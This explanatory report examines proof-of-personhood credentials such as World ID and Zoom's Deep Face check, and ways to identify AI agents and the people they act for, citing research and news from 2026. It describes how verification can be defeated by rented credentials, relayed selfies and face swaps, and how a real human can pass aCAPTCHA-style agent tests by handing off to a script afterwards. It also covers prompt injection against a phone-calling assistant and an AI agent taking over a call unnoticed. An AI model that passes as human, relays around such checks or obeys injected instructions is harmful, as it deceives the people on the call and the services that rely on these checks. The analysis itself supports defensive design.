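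People can also try to get duplicates deliberately. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested a duplicate check on photographs of faces and found that people who changed their appearance got past it in 1.8% of attempts. If each try were independent, ten tries would give a 17% chance of a second credential, so the issuer has to limit attempts by people it can't yet identify. Wang and colleagues suggest staffing the enrolment station. They also describe failures unrelated to accuracy. For example, an applicant who opens two enrolment sessions at once might receive two credentials because neither check finds an earlier record.

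The comparison also requires trust in whoever runs it. World's published method splits the iris data among several parties. According to Wang and colleagues, the method's security depends on those parties following the protocol and on a majority of them being honest.

**Vouching** requires no documents or scans. A system starts with a few trusted members and spreads trust through their contacts. Software then looks for groups of accounts with few links to the rest, on the assumption that a fraudster can't persuade many real people to vouch for fake accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work showing that attacks at the edge of the network defeat some of these methods, since honest people there also have few links. "Pseudonym parties" avoid this problem by having everyone attend a gathering at the same time and giving each person one token.

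World ID has the most visible commercial use in 2026. In April its developer announced new or expanded integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and others, but the company has struggled to attract everyday users, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Altman co-founded both the company and OpenAI, where Adler worked. A member of the company also contributed to the ideas in the 2024 paper, which states that it doesn't endorse World ID. The Canadian province of British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential when the paper appeared.

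### Can an AI enrol?

Adler and colleagues based their case on the fact that AI in 2024 could not pass as a person in the physical world or forge strong cryptography.

The claim about the physical world still holds at a staffed counter, because today's robots don't look human and would also have to walk in and be scanned.

People can also enrol online. Adler and colleagues would accept a passport as evidence that its holder once went through the necessary steps in person. The passport's chip can prove that the document is genuine, but the applicant may have stolen it. Issuers usually ask for a selfie or a short video to connect the applicant to the passport, but Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fake both. Remote enrolment therefore relies on the same face checks that personhood credentials were supposed to make unnecessary.

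### Can AI break the cryptography?

This assumption looks weaker than it did in 2024. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so a software patch would not remove them. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

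US agencies had announced the discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected systems. NIST (2026), which wrote the post-quantum standards, assessed the results Anthropic had reported and remains confident in the standards, but wants organisations to adopt them much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

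The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether any personhood credential uses one. World's published code library for World ID signs with an elliptic-curve method. Lily Chen of NIST explains that elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, depend on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. World ID will therefore need new signatures eventually, regardless of what the AI models found.

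If someone found a fast way to calculate *s* from *C* in the example above, an attacker who used the same method to work out the issuer's secret key could sign credentials for people who don't exist. The issuer could recover by changing its algorithm and reissuing every credential. But the loss of privacy would be permanent, because anyone with the issuer's old records could calculate Ana's *s*, recompute her pseudonyms at every service and connect everything she had done under them. Making *C* with a hash function would block this attack on her privacy, because a hash doesn't depend on the same mathematics.

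Old records may also be public. According to World, an earlier version of World ID used a blockchain to publish a value derived from each holder's private key. Nobody can withdraw such records. How much they would reveal after a breakthrough depends on how the software calculated them.

World has begun to replace some of its cryptography. In September 2026 it announced ProveKit, a tool for making zero-knowledge proofs. A spokesperson told The Block (2026) that the best-known attacks on it, including quantum ones, should remain infeasible. The company is also considering support for Groth16, the elliptic-curve proof system that the previous version of World ID used, because blockchains can verify its proofs efficiently.

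Issuers should now expect AI to find flaws in the cryptography behind their credentials, which Adler and colleagues treated as something AI could not get past. A credential can survive the discovery of such a flaw if its issuer can replace the algorithm quickly.

### The issuer's power

An issuer decides who counts as a person. It could refuse dissidents, or restrict which services may accept its credentials. It could also issue credentials for people who don't exist and use them itself. Unlinkability would make this hard to notice, because a service can't tell which credential was used to produce a proof.

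To reduce these dangers, Adler and colleagues recommend audits, open software, democratic oversight and storing as little data as possible. For instance, an issuer that relies on identity cards can record that a card number has been used without recording which credential it issued for that card. This makes a lost credential harder to cancel, since the issuer doesn't know which one to revoke. If it simply issues replacements, a banned user can claim to have lost his credential and come back under a new pseudonym. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry periods as a partial solution.

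Adler and colleagues' main answer to the issuer's power is to have several issuers, so that people who distrust one can use another. This weakens the limit on accounts, because with three accepted issuers, one person could open three accounts at a service or return twice after being banned. They accept this, arguing that three accounts are far less useful for mass deception than a hundred. A service could reduce this duplication by choosing issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as two states that each require residence. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also privately check whether an applicant has already used it with another issuer.

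The compromise is reasonable for a social network that wants to stop one person from running thousands of accounts. It is less suitable for a vote, where even a second ballot matters. It also weakens with each issuer a service adds, and a service with users around the world might need dozens to avoid excluding people.

### Credentials for rent

The most serious objection is that real people can enrol and then let somebody else use their credentials. Adler and colleagues reply that the one-per-person limit keeps the supply small and the price high, since sellers give up their only credential from that issuer. Expiry or re-authentication should also limit how long a buyer can use the credential. If services limit how many accounts each credential can open, one willing person cannot verify a large number of bots.

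These measures work better against theft than against a willing seller, who can return for each new check if paid. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024) describes this happening in a network that rewarded members for periodically showing they were not bots. The rewards were only about $2 to $14 every few weeks, but they gave better-informed participants a reason to control other people's accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of all entities, controlled at least 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards, and three of the 23 controlled around 19% of accounts.

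That network paid people to take part, which an ordinary credential might not do, so its figures can't be used to predict how common renting would be elsewhere. But they show that a periodic test of humanity can work as designed while a few controllers run many of the accounts. Renting was also cheap. At $14 each, a fraud ring could rent 1,000 people for $14,000. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that a system such as World ID can guarantee its limits only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

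Even without any renting, Ana could verify her own account and let an AI agent do the talking, and every proof from her phone would still be valid.

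## Tying a credential to the person on the call

A valid proof from Ana's phone doesn't show that she is the person on the call. Connecting the proof to the speaker is called the binding problem, and it is harder for a personhood credential than for a passport. A border officer can compare a traveller with her passport photo, but a personhood credential hides its holder's name and face, so the others on the call have nothing to compare the speaker with.

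### Lending, renting and relaying

Suppose Ana lends her brother her phone and its PIN, and he joins a meeting as a verified human. He is human, but if the service had banned him, he can now return under her pseudonym. Renting out the credential works the same way, except that Ana gets paid and may not know what the renter is doing in her name.

Someone can rent a credential without having its owner's phone. When the other party on a call asks an AI agent for proof of personhood, the agent can forward the request to a paid worker, who approves it on her own phone, and then pass back the result. Including a fresh random number in the request doesn't prevent this relay. If the worker earns $6 an hour and takes a minute per approval, each approval costs 10 cents.

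Ana might also give an AI agent access to her unlocked phone for an honest purpose, such as answering her messages. If the credential app requires only a tap, the agent can provide it. A fingerprint or face check before each proof would stop the agent from giving a proof alone, but Ana could still touch the sensor whenever the agent asked her to.

Since a cooperative holder will pass any test of herself, a useful check has to examine the call as well.

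### How World ID Deep Face works

World's answer for Zoom meetings, called Deep Face, compares the holder's face with the picture on the call. Zoom (2026) and World describe the process in their announcements:

1. The participant enrols at an Orb, World's device for photographing faces and irises. It checks that she has not enrolled before, encrypts the images and sends them to her phone, according to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. Her phone keeps a digitally signed image of her face.
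2. When she joins a meeting, she takes a selfie in World's app. The app runs a liveness test, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera now.
3. Zoom supplies a frame from the live video that the other participants see.
4. Software on her device compares the enrolment image, the selfie and the frame.
5. If all three match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on her video tile and profile.

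A host can set up a waiting room that admits only people who pass, or ask for a new check during the call. Zoom and the company using the system receive a statement that the participant is human and matches her enrolment. The other participants see the badge, whether or not they use World ID. Zoom says that neither it nor the other participants receive any personal data from the check, though they already have her video and the name on her account.

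Zoom announced the integration on 17 April 2026 and invited organisations to join a beta test. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* reported in May that the beta had opened. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Zoom's enterprise customers gained general access on 18 October. World offers to put an Orb in a customer's office so that employees can enrol there. Its first partners include Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm have also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence that other firms want the product.

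### What a match establishes

Deep Face should stop a stranger who uses a face swap to look like the finance chief. If he uses his own World ID, the face on the call won't match his enrolment image and selfie. He also can't show his real face to the app and the false one to the meeting, because the app checks the picture that everyone sees. Deep Face doesn't depend on finding traces of editing, a method that Zoom and World both consider increasingly unreliable as video generators improve, according to The Next Web.

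But a fraudster using a good face swap of the finance chief could trick him into taking the selfie by telling him that another meeting requires it. The enrolment image and the selfie would be genuine, and the frame would show a copy of his face, so all three could match. Whether this relay would work depends on how the app ties a check to a particular account and meeting, and on whether it shows him their names before he takes the selfie. Neither company's announcement explains this. Someone who rents out her World ID could do the same deliberately, taking the selfie herself while an AI-driven copy of her face attends the meeting.

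The table shows how the earlier examples would probably turn out, judging from the published description:

| Situation | Credential alone | Credential with a Deep Face check |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lends her phone to her brother | Passes | Fails, because his face doesn't match |
| An agent relays the request to a worker | Passes | Fails, unless the call shows the worker's face |
| An agent operates Ana's unlocked phone | Passes | Fails, unless Ana takes the selfie and the call shows her face |
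| A paid human impostor uses his own World ID | Passes | Passes |

The last row matters most for payment fraud, because the badge doesn't confirm a name. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, says the badge signals that people are who they claim to be, and World says the match confirms "the real, verified human who is expected". Zoom claims only that the participant is human and matches their own enrolment. A fraudster could therefore open a Zoom account in the finance chief's name, show his own face and get a genuine badge. Close colleagues would notice, but a supplier who had never met the finance chief might be reassured. The employer could prevent this by recording which World ID belongs to which employee and rejecting any other.

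### After the check

After one successful check, the badge stays on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days, Torpey reports. Someone renting out an account would then need to take one selfie a day, or about 12 a year at the longest setting. Zoom also lets each user have more than one device, so one person could pass the check on a laptop in the morning and another could use the account on a tablet that afternoon. If the badge depends only on the earlier check, the second person would still have it.

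Matt Moynahan, the chief executive of GetReal Security, criticises World ID as a "point-in-time verification system" in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. He has a commercial interest because his company sells protection against deepfakes, but the criticism fits the 24-hour badge. World replies that the new version of World ID has sessions, which let a service confirm that the same verified human is present throughout an interaction. A session can show that the same World ID is still in use, but the software has to repeat the face comparison to show that the same face is still on the call.

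Hosts can ask for repeat checks, and unannounced ones are more useful. If an AI copy of Ana attends for a fraction *q* of a meeting, then *m* checks at random moments have this chance of falling in its time:

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If the copy is there for 45 minutes of an hour-long meeting, one randomly timed check has a 75% chance of happening while it is there, and two checks have a 94% chance that at least one does. But if Ana is sitting next to the laptop, she can move back into view before taking the selfie, and she might not need to if the copy is lifelike.

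McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that three other companies, Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop, are adding detection of fraud and AI agents that runs throughout a conversation. This would cover the time between identity checks, but it has the same false alarms that make detectors hard to rely on.

Another gap is the voice, which matters more than the face when someone asks for a money transfer. World says Deep Face analyses only video, so a synthetic voice could accompany a genuine face. Zoom also lets people join by computer and use a telephone for the sound, in which case the badge on the video tile doesn't verify who is speaking on the phone.

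The signature protects the enrolment image, but malware on the phone might still undermine the comparison by feeding the app a false selfie or changing the result, unless secure hardware on the phone prevents it. An attacker who controls the viewer's computer could draw a badge on any tile. Even without compromising either device, a fraudster could paint a blue badge onto his own video and hope that nobody checks whether it also appears on his profile.

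### No independent tests

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Deep Face. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* describes a demonstration at World's launch event in April that featured a deepfake of Alex Blania, who runs the company that develops World ID, and ended with the real Blania completing the selfie check from a hospital bed. The demonstration shows that the system can accept a genuine user, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed. The two companies' announcements give no error rates.

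A useful test would include face swaps of enrolled people, relayed selfies, cooperative holders and compromised phones. It would also need many attempts, because even if 300 independent attacks all failed, the testers could only be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 1%. False rejections matter too, because a system that wrongly rejected 2% of genuine participants would shut out at least one person in about 18% of ten-person meetings (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

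### Company sign-in and passkeys

An employer can also vouch for people in a meeting through its own login system. Okta (2023), which sells such systems, introduced a version for end-to-end encrypted Zoom meetings. Deep Face presumably can't work in those meetings, because it needs Zoom to supply the video. Beyond Identity's *RealityCheck* puts a badge on each participant's video showing whether they have logged in through the company's system, and gives details in a side panel. Unlike Deep Face, it can show the employee that the person asking for money is logged in as the finance chief.

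The strongest logins use passkeys, which are secret keys that stay on a device or in a protected account. Some people keep one on a hardware key, a small device they plug in and touch. During login, the device signs the site's random challenge together with the address of the site the person is visiting.

If a fraudster lures the finance chief to a lookalike site and relays the real site's challenge, the signature will cover the wrong address and the real site will reject it. During a call, a meeting app could ask for a new signature that also covers the meeting's number. The app could then reject a signature obtained for another meeting.

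A passkey still proves only that someone unlocked the device and approved the login. If the finance chief walks away from a laptop that has already joined the meeting, an assistant or an AI agent can take over with the badge still showing. Deep Face is better at catching an assistant with a different face, while company sign-in is better at catching an outsider using someone else's name. If a company used both and linked each employee's World ID to their work account, an attacker would have to defeat two different checks.

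The login is also only as secure as the procedure for replacing it. UNC's *Zoom Identity Verification* describes how the university's help desk checks people before tasks such as changing their multi-factor authentication, the proof they need besides a password. The person shows their face and an identity document on Zoom, and staff may not use phone or chat instead. That rule made sense when video was hard to fake, but a fraudster with a face swap and a forged card might now persuade a help desk to register his device, after which every company login he makes will be valid.

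### When a real person speaks through AI

People can also use AI for part of a conversation without handing it over entirely. "A human is on the call" may then mean that a person is in front of the camera, or that the words are hers. Deep Face tests only the former:

| What the person does | Is "I am a human" true? | Source of the picture and sound | Would Deep Face accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
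| Reads lines that an AI supplies | Yes | Camera, natural voice | Yes |
| Appears as a cartoon avatar | Yes | Generated picture, natural voice | Probably not |
| Appears as a lifelike avatar of herself | Yes, while she controls it | Generated picture, natural voice | Possibly |
| Uses a speech device because of a disability | Yes | Camera, synthetic voice | Yes, if she can take the selfie |
| Uses live translation | Yes | Camera, synthetic voice | Probably |

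In every row, she can also truthfully claim to be a named human and the same contact as before, but she needs a company login or a known account to support those claims. Control of a phone number is a separate matter. The claim "I am this AI agent" doesn't apply as long as she decides what to communicate. Her authority to make a request depends on her job or on who has given her permission, whatever software she uses.

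Reading out an AI's answers causes the most trouble in a job interview. The applicant is a real person and the badge is correct, but the interviewer wanted to find out whether she understands the subject. Who wrote the words matters less in the finance officer case, because if the real finance chief reads out a payment request that an AI drafted, he is still the one making it.

The check can be wrong about avatars in two ways. It would probably reject a person who appears as a cartoon, and it might accept a lifelike avatar of her after she has left and an AI agent has taken control. The claim "I am a human" becomes false when the agent takes over, even though nothing on the screen has changed. The other people in the meeting would then need to know which agent they were dealing with and what she had allowed it to do.

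Deep Face ignores sound, which helps someone who can't speak and types her words into a speech device. A voice detector could flag her as a fake every time she joined a call. She may still have trouble with the face check if she can't hold a phone steady, or if illness has changed her face since she enrolled. A host who requires the badge should offer her another way in, such as a call-back through a contact the company already has on file.

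Live translation can misstate what a correctly identified speaker said. Suppose a supplier says "fifteen thousand" in Italian and the software translates this as "fifty thousand" in English. She is human and is who she says she is, and she may be entitled to ask for €15,000. Neither a face match nor a company login would reveal the mistake, so the customer should confirm the figure in writing before paying.

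## Identifying an AI agent and the person it acts for

A company login or a face match identifies a person, but an AI agent has no face, and the software behind its voice can change between calls. The receptionist in the clinic call needs to know which agent is calling, whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. Engineers have fairly good ways to answer these questions, but most of the working systems are for web traffic, and very few work for phone calls.

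### What "the same agent" means

Suppose a patient, Rosa, has a booking assistant that phones the clinic on Monday and again on Thursday. In between, the company that runs it has switched to a newer language model, rewritten its instructions and connected it to Rosa's calendar. Thursday's call also comes from a fresh copy of the program on another server. Whether the same agent called twice depends on why somebody is asking. The four kinds of AI identity that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish are useful here because they last for different lengths of time:

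| What an ID could name | When it changes | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | When the developer retrains or replaces it | A body that certifies models |
| The configured agent | When the company edits its instructions, tools or logins | A clinic deciding whether to accept this assistant |
| The running copy | Often with every call | An investigator asking what happened on Thursday |
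| The delegated authority | When Rosa grants, changes or withdraws it | A receptionist asked to move the appointment |

The same question arises under the EU's AI Act, which requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Somebody therefore has to decide whether an updated system is still the one that passed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) bases the answer on the system's intended function and on standards of trustworthy functioning that depend on the setting. Rosa's assistant is probably still the same system on Thursday by that test. The test is sensible for a regulator, but it wouldn't help a clinic find out why Thursday's call cancelled the wrong appointment.

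Chan and Kolt (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, attach IDs to individual running copies, or "instances", of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. They compare this to an aircraft's ID, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about other 747s. An AI caller's ID could similarly lead to the safety certificates of the system behind it. It could also help determine whom to investigate after an incident, or show whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and Kolt consider IDs most worthwhile where an AI could have a large effect on the world, such as in financial transactions or contact with real people.

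*AICID* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, shows what an agent's record might contain: a persistent identifier, the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator, and links to its published work. The agent can use the same identifier from paper to paper. A clinic receiving a call from an agent would also need a way to identify that particular call, because thousands of copies of an assistant could share one identifier.

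A useful ID for the clinic call would therefore identify the company responsible, the versions of the assistant and its model, and this particular call. The company matters most because the clinic can complain to it. The versions are harder to identify reliably. A hash of the assistant's instructions changes even if someone only corrects a typo, but not when someone on the phone persuades the assistant to do something else. Developers describe their models in documents called model cards, but a card cannot prove cryptographically that the model now running is the one it describes.

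Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, as the most mature option for authentication. SPIFFE checks a program's properties before issuing it a short-lived certificate. They write that this authenticates "the container and not the content", so a trusted program can still do something unexpected.

### Delegation, step by step

An agent ID doesn't show that a particular person asked for the call. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs.

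Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used web standards. OAuth lets someone give a calendar service access to her airline bookings without handing over her airline password. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement about who she is. For the clinic call, the process might go like this:

1. Rosa logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users. The provider signs a *user ID token* with information about her.
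2. She registers the assistant with the provider. The assistant gets an *agent-ID token*, which contains a unique identifier and can also describe its abilities and limitations. The company that runs the assistant could do this in the background.
3. Rosa signs a *delegation token*, which contains hashes of the other two tokens and a list of what the assistant may do.
4. The assistant presents the tokens to the clinic.

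A simplified delegation token might look like this:

```
{ "user":    "hash of Rosa's ID token",
  "agent":   "hash of the assistant's ID token",
  "allowed": ["see free slots", "move appointment 4471"],
  "expires": "2026-12-08 17:00",
  "status":  "where to check for revocation" }
```

The clinic's software checks the signatures and the hashes, then compares the request with the list of permitted actions. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Rosa's permission to a different agent. The software should also send the assistant a fresh challenge to sign, so that nobody can reuse an earlier response. It also has to match the Rosa named in the token to a patient in its records. South and colleagues would accept an identity as simple as an email account, but that would be enough only if the clinic already had the address on file.

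Rosa would probably give her instructions in ordinary words, such as "move my appointment, but stay out of my test results". South and colleagues advise against relying on a language model to enforce these instructions, because the wording may be ambiguous and an attacker could manipulate the model. Instead, a model would translate them into exact rules about which records the agent can read or change, and Rosa would check the translation. Ordinary software would then enforce the rules, so the clinic's system would block a request for Rosa's blood tests even if someone tricked the agent into making it.

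The token expires, which limits the damage if it is stolen or forgotten. If Rosa withdraws permission before then, the clinic has to find out. If its software checks for revocations once an hour, an agent that loses its permission at 12:01 might carry on until 13:00.

A person may also withdraw permission while a request is still pending. Suppose the assistant asks the clinic to give Rosa the first slot that becomes free, she withdraws her permission the next day, and a slot opens a week later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) warns that delayed actions can outlast the approvals behind them. The clinic should therefore check the permission again just before it moves the appointment.

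If the assistant passes part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permission has to be narrower than the assistant's. For example, a sub-agent that only looks for a suitable time should be able to see free slots but not move the appointment. Its permission should expire no later than the assistant's.

Tokens called macaroons can enforce this rule. The clinic holds a secret key *K* and computes *t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "appointment 4471"), where HMAC is a hash that depends on a key. It gives *t*₀ to the assistant. To restrict the sub-agent, the assistant computes *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "see free slots only") and passes on *t*₁ with the text of both conditions. The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove the assistant's restriction because it can't compute *t*₀ from *t*₁. To check a token, the clinic recomputes the chain from *K* and the listed conditions.

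Zhou and Zhang describe a research system that combines macaroons with software that chooses permissions to suit the task. The cryptography stops permissions from growing, but if a language model chooses them, they may be too broad from the start. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single delegation well, but no deployed standard exists for verifying a chain of several delegations.

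### Borrowing the user's login

Rosa could avoid all this by giving the assistant her username and password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, warns that services often can't tell agents apart from their users, and calls for explicit delegation instead.

The assistant can use Rosa's password to open everything she can, including her test results. If it moves her appointment, the clinic's log will record the change as Rosa's, which makes a later dispute hard to settle. She has to change her password to stop the assistant.

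The clinic also can't allow for an agent's limitations if it doesn't know it is dealing with an agent. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor, but the agent can read only text and misses a specialist's video assessment. The agent adds a standard warning that it has not used all the available information. The doctor overlooks the warning and may choose the wrong treatment.

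Agents that operate a web browser are especially hard to control because they use the same buttons and forms as a person, which bypasses the controls on software access. Similarly, if the receptionist identifies callers by name and date of birth, an assistant with a natural voice can pass as Rosa on the phone by giving her details, and so can a stranger's agent that has them.

### What exists for the web

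Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol, lets websites check who sent an automated request. The agent's operator registers a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching secret key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) reports that Cloudflare already has a programme for agents with signed traffic. The signature identifies the agent or its operator, but not the customer the agent is acting for. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Visa has built a payment protocol on top of Web Bot Auth that lets shops link a registered agent to a customer.

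The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects AI models to outside tools and data. Its original design had no authentication, but it now uses a newer version of OAuth. If the clinic offered its booking system through MCP, Rosa could authorise her assistant much as she would link two apps. South describes two gaps in MCP. Its registration approach let any program sign up, which created large numbers of anonymous clients, and it doesn't fully standardise how a server proves its authority when it passes an agent's request to another service.

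Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) helps agents find and communicate with each other. Each agent has an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent can do. A secure web connection can show which domain the card came from, but nobody verifies the abilities listed on the card. Xu and colleagues point out that even a human could publish one. A2A leaves permissions to other protocols. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and Lombardo, 2026) proposes handling them with OAuth and existing methods of identifying running programs.

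Agents can also use personhood credentials. South and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation, so that an online space for humans could admit an agent acting for a verified person. World is extending World ID to agents in a similar way. This could help a website limit how many agents each person runs, but it wouldn't help the clinic much, because the receptionist would learn that some human was behind the call but not that it was Rosa.

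All of these systems are most useful when an agent can connect directly to a clinic's booking software, but an agent that can do so has little reason to phone.

### What reaches a phone call

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) carries the setup messages for internet calls, including STIR/SHAKEN tokens. *Problem Statement for an AI-Session-ID in SIP* (Serafini, 2026) proposes adding a label, the AI-Session-ID, that would stay the same throughout a conversation involving AI. Without it, when an AI transfers a caller to a human and later takes the call back, each part may get a new call identifier, and the company's systems can lose track of the conversation.

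Despite its name, the label would not prove that an AI was calling or show who was behind it. Serafini specifies that the label must not encode the user's identity or give whoever holds it access to the conversation's data. Dale replied in *Request for comments on draft-nser-sip-ai-problem-statement-00* that SIP can already pass on such a label when it transfers a call. The draft expired in August 2026.

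*AI Preferences for Real-Time Protocol Bindings* (Bisht, 2026), another draft that expired that month, defines a header, AI-Pref, that specifies how AI systems may use a call's data, such as how long they may keep it. The header does not identify the caller. No extension of STIR appears to mark a caller as an AI.

*Verifiable Voice Protocol* (Hardman, 2026) describes the protocol that comes closest to what the clinic needs. It gives a sample token for a call to arrange an appointment, with the machine-readable goal "negotiate.schedule". The caller's file of credentials must prove that whoever places the call has permission to call for that purpose. To prevent replay, the token should expire after about 15 seconds, roughly the time the other phone takes to start ringing.

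The credentials can also show that someone has delegated authority to an AI. Hardman mentions this for an AI that answers calls, where the caller's software could check whether the AI may take calls at that hour or in that region. Callers use the same kind of file, so Rosa's assistant could in principle present similar evidence. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, has a related project, Open Verifiable Calling, which aims to add proof of the caller's identity and intent to calls, including AI-assisted ones. The project has not yet produced technical standards.

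The table shows how far each system extends to live conversation:

| System | Phone calls | Text chat |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | No | Only if the chat runs through a website that checks the signatures |
| MCP and A2A | No | They connect programs, but don't identify an agent to a person in a chat |
| AI-Session-ID and AI-Pref | Expired drafts that don't identify the caller | No |
| Verifiable Voice Protocol | Draft | Hardman says its evidence can also be used with verifiable messaging |

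Even with Web Bot Auth, a person chatting through a website would learn that the other party was an agent only if the site displayed the result of the check. If the chat used a connection that stayed open, the agent's signature would cover only the request that opened the connection.

The clinic could combine its website and phone line. The assistant would submit its tokens through the website and receive a single-use reference number, which it would read out on the phone. The receptionist could enter the number and see what Rosa had allowed the assistant to do. Without such a system, the receptionist can call Rosa on the phone number the clinic has on file.

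### Proving that a caller is an AI

An honest agent can announce that it is an AI, and say whom it is calling for where the law requires this. But some websites are meant only for agents, and a human who joined one could mislead the agents there. Operators of other sites welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts that flood the sites with junk.

Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA to admit agents and exclude humans and scripts. It reverses the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. In each of three rounds, a server sends a dense technical passage and a question with a short answer. The passages average 682 tokens, or about 500 words, and later ones refer back to earlier ones. Each answer must arrive within 15 seconds, which should be too little time for a person. A simple script shouldn't be able to understand the text.

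The researchers did not test any people. They estimated a minimum human time from published research, assuming that people read five tokens a second, take 0.35 seconds to make a choice and type 0.9 tokens a second. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

*T* ≥ 682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 148 seconds

Someone who skimmed the passage could beat this figure, though probably not by enough to finish in 15 seconds.

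The researchers tested the system on Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, which took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. They reported that 18 of 20 sessions passed, but that figure reflects only whether the answers arrived in time. Some sessions ended early after wrong answers, so the researchers recorded 47 rounds instead of the 60 that 20 complete three-round sessions would have produced. A session that ends early misses at most two rounds, so at least seven ended early and at most 13 can have passed the whole test.

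Proof-of-Agentness, the later system by Xu and Li, has the more modest aim of finding evidence that a language model took part in an interaction, which would make mass abuse by scripts more expensive. Its challenges are questions about long reports that software assembles from templates. Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly (96.5%), while two simple text-processing scripts scored 21% and 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per challenge.

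Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour on a test shopping site. They recorded 720 visits by twelve people and various bots and agents, then trained four classifiers to tell the groups apart. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks that were not in the training data. All four correctly labelled every human visit in the test, but the test included only 24 such visits, from four people. Two labelled about 13% of bot visits as agent visits.

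The main objection to these tests is that a human using an AI can pass them. Xu and colleagues reply that a person who takes any part in answering aCAPTCHA will be too slow, and that if the AI answers everything by itself, an agent is present. This holds only during the test, because the person can take over as soon as it ends. This reverses the relay in which a paid worker approves a proof of personhood for an AI. Xu and Li acknowledge a similar problem, in which a client uses a language model to pass the challenge and then lets a script do the rest. Testing more often would help, but it would also take honest agents more time and money.

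Neither test was designed for a phone call. Reading 500 words aloud takes more than three minutes at an ordinary pace. Xu and colleagues suggest a version with synthetic speech too fast for people to follow, but they have not built it. Even if they did, it would do little to help the receptionist, because Rosa's assistant and an impostor's agent would both pass.

### A genuine agent can still do harm

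Even if the clinic confirms that the assistant's ID and Rosa's permission are genuine, the assistant could move her appointment to a day when she is away, because she allowed it to choose any free slot. It might also tell the receptionist about a private illness to explain why she needs an earlier date. The delegation token can't prevent this disclosure, because it limits only what the clinic's system will do for the assistant, not what the assistant says aloud. Rosa would have to keep the information from the assistant. South and colleagues suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal life, which would help.

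Other people may also change what an agent does during a call. Language models receive instructions and ordinary information in the same form, so whoever answers the phone can try to give the agent a new task, an attack called prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang argue that information an agent picks up may influence its decisions but should not give it new authority. If the receptionist says that Tuesday is full, the assistant should look for another day, but it should not read out Rosa's card number to someone on the line who claims to be from her bank. Even if the attack succeeds, the assistant's ID will remain valid, because its model and key have not changed.

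Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. An ID makes it easier to compare the two over time. If several clinics find that one company's assistants keep cancelling the wrong appointments, they can refuse calls from that company, but only after patients have lost their appointments. Otsuka and colleagues also found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so a clinic might know whose agent made a mistake and still not know who has to pay for it.

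## Laws that require AI to say it is AI

An AI agent that says it is an AI at the start of a call is making a disclosure. Authentication gives the other party a way to check what the agent discloses. A receptionist can usually believe a caller who says "I am an AI", because few impostors gain anything by pretending to be software. The claim "I am calling for Rosa" needs more checking, because an impostor has good reason to make it. The European Union now expects AI agents to disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for, while US federal law requires less.

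### The EU's duty to inform

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

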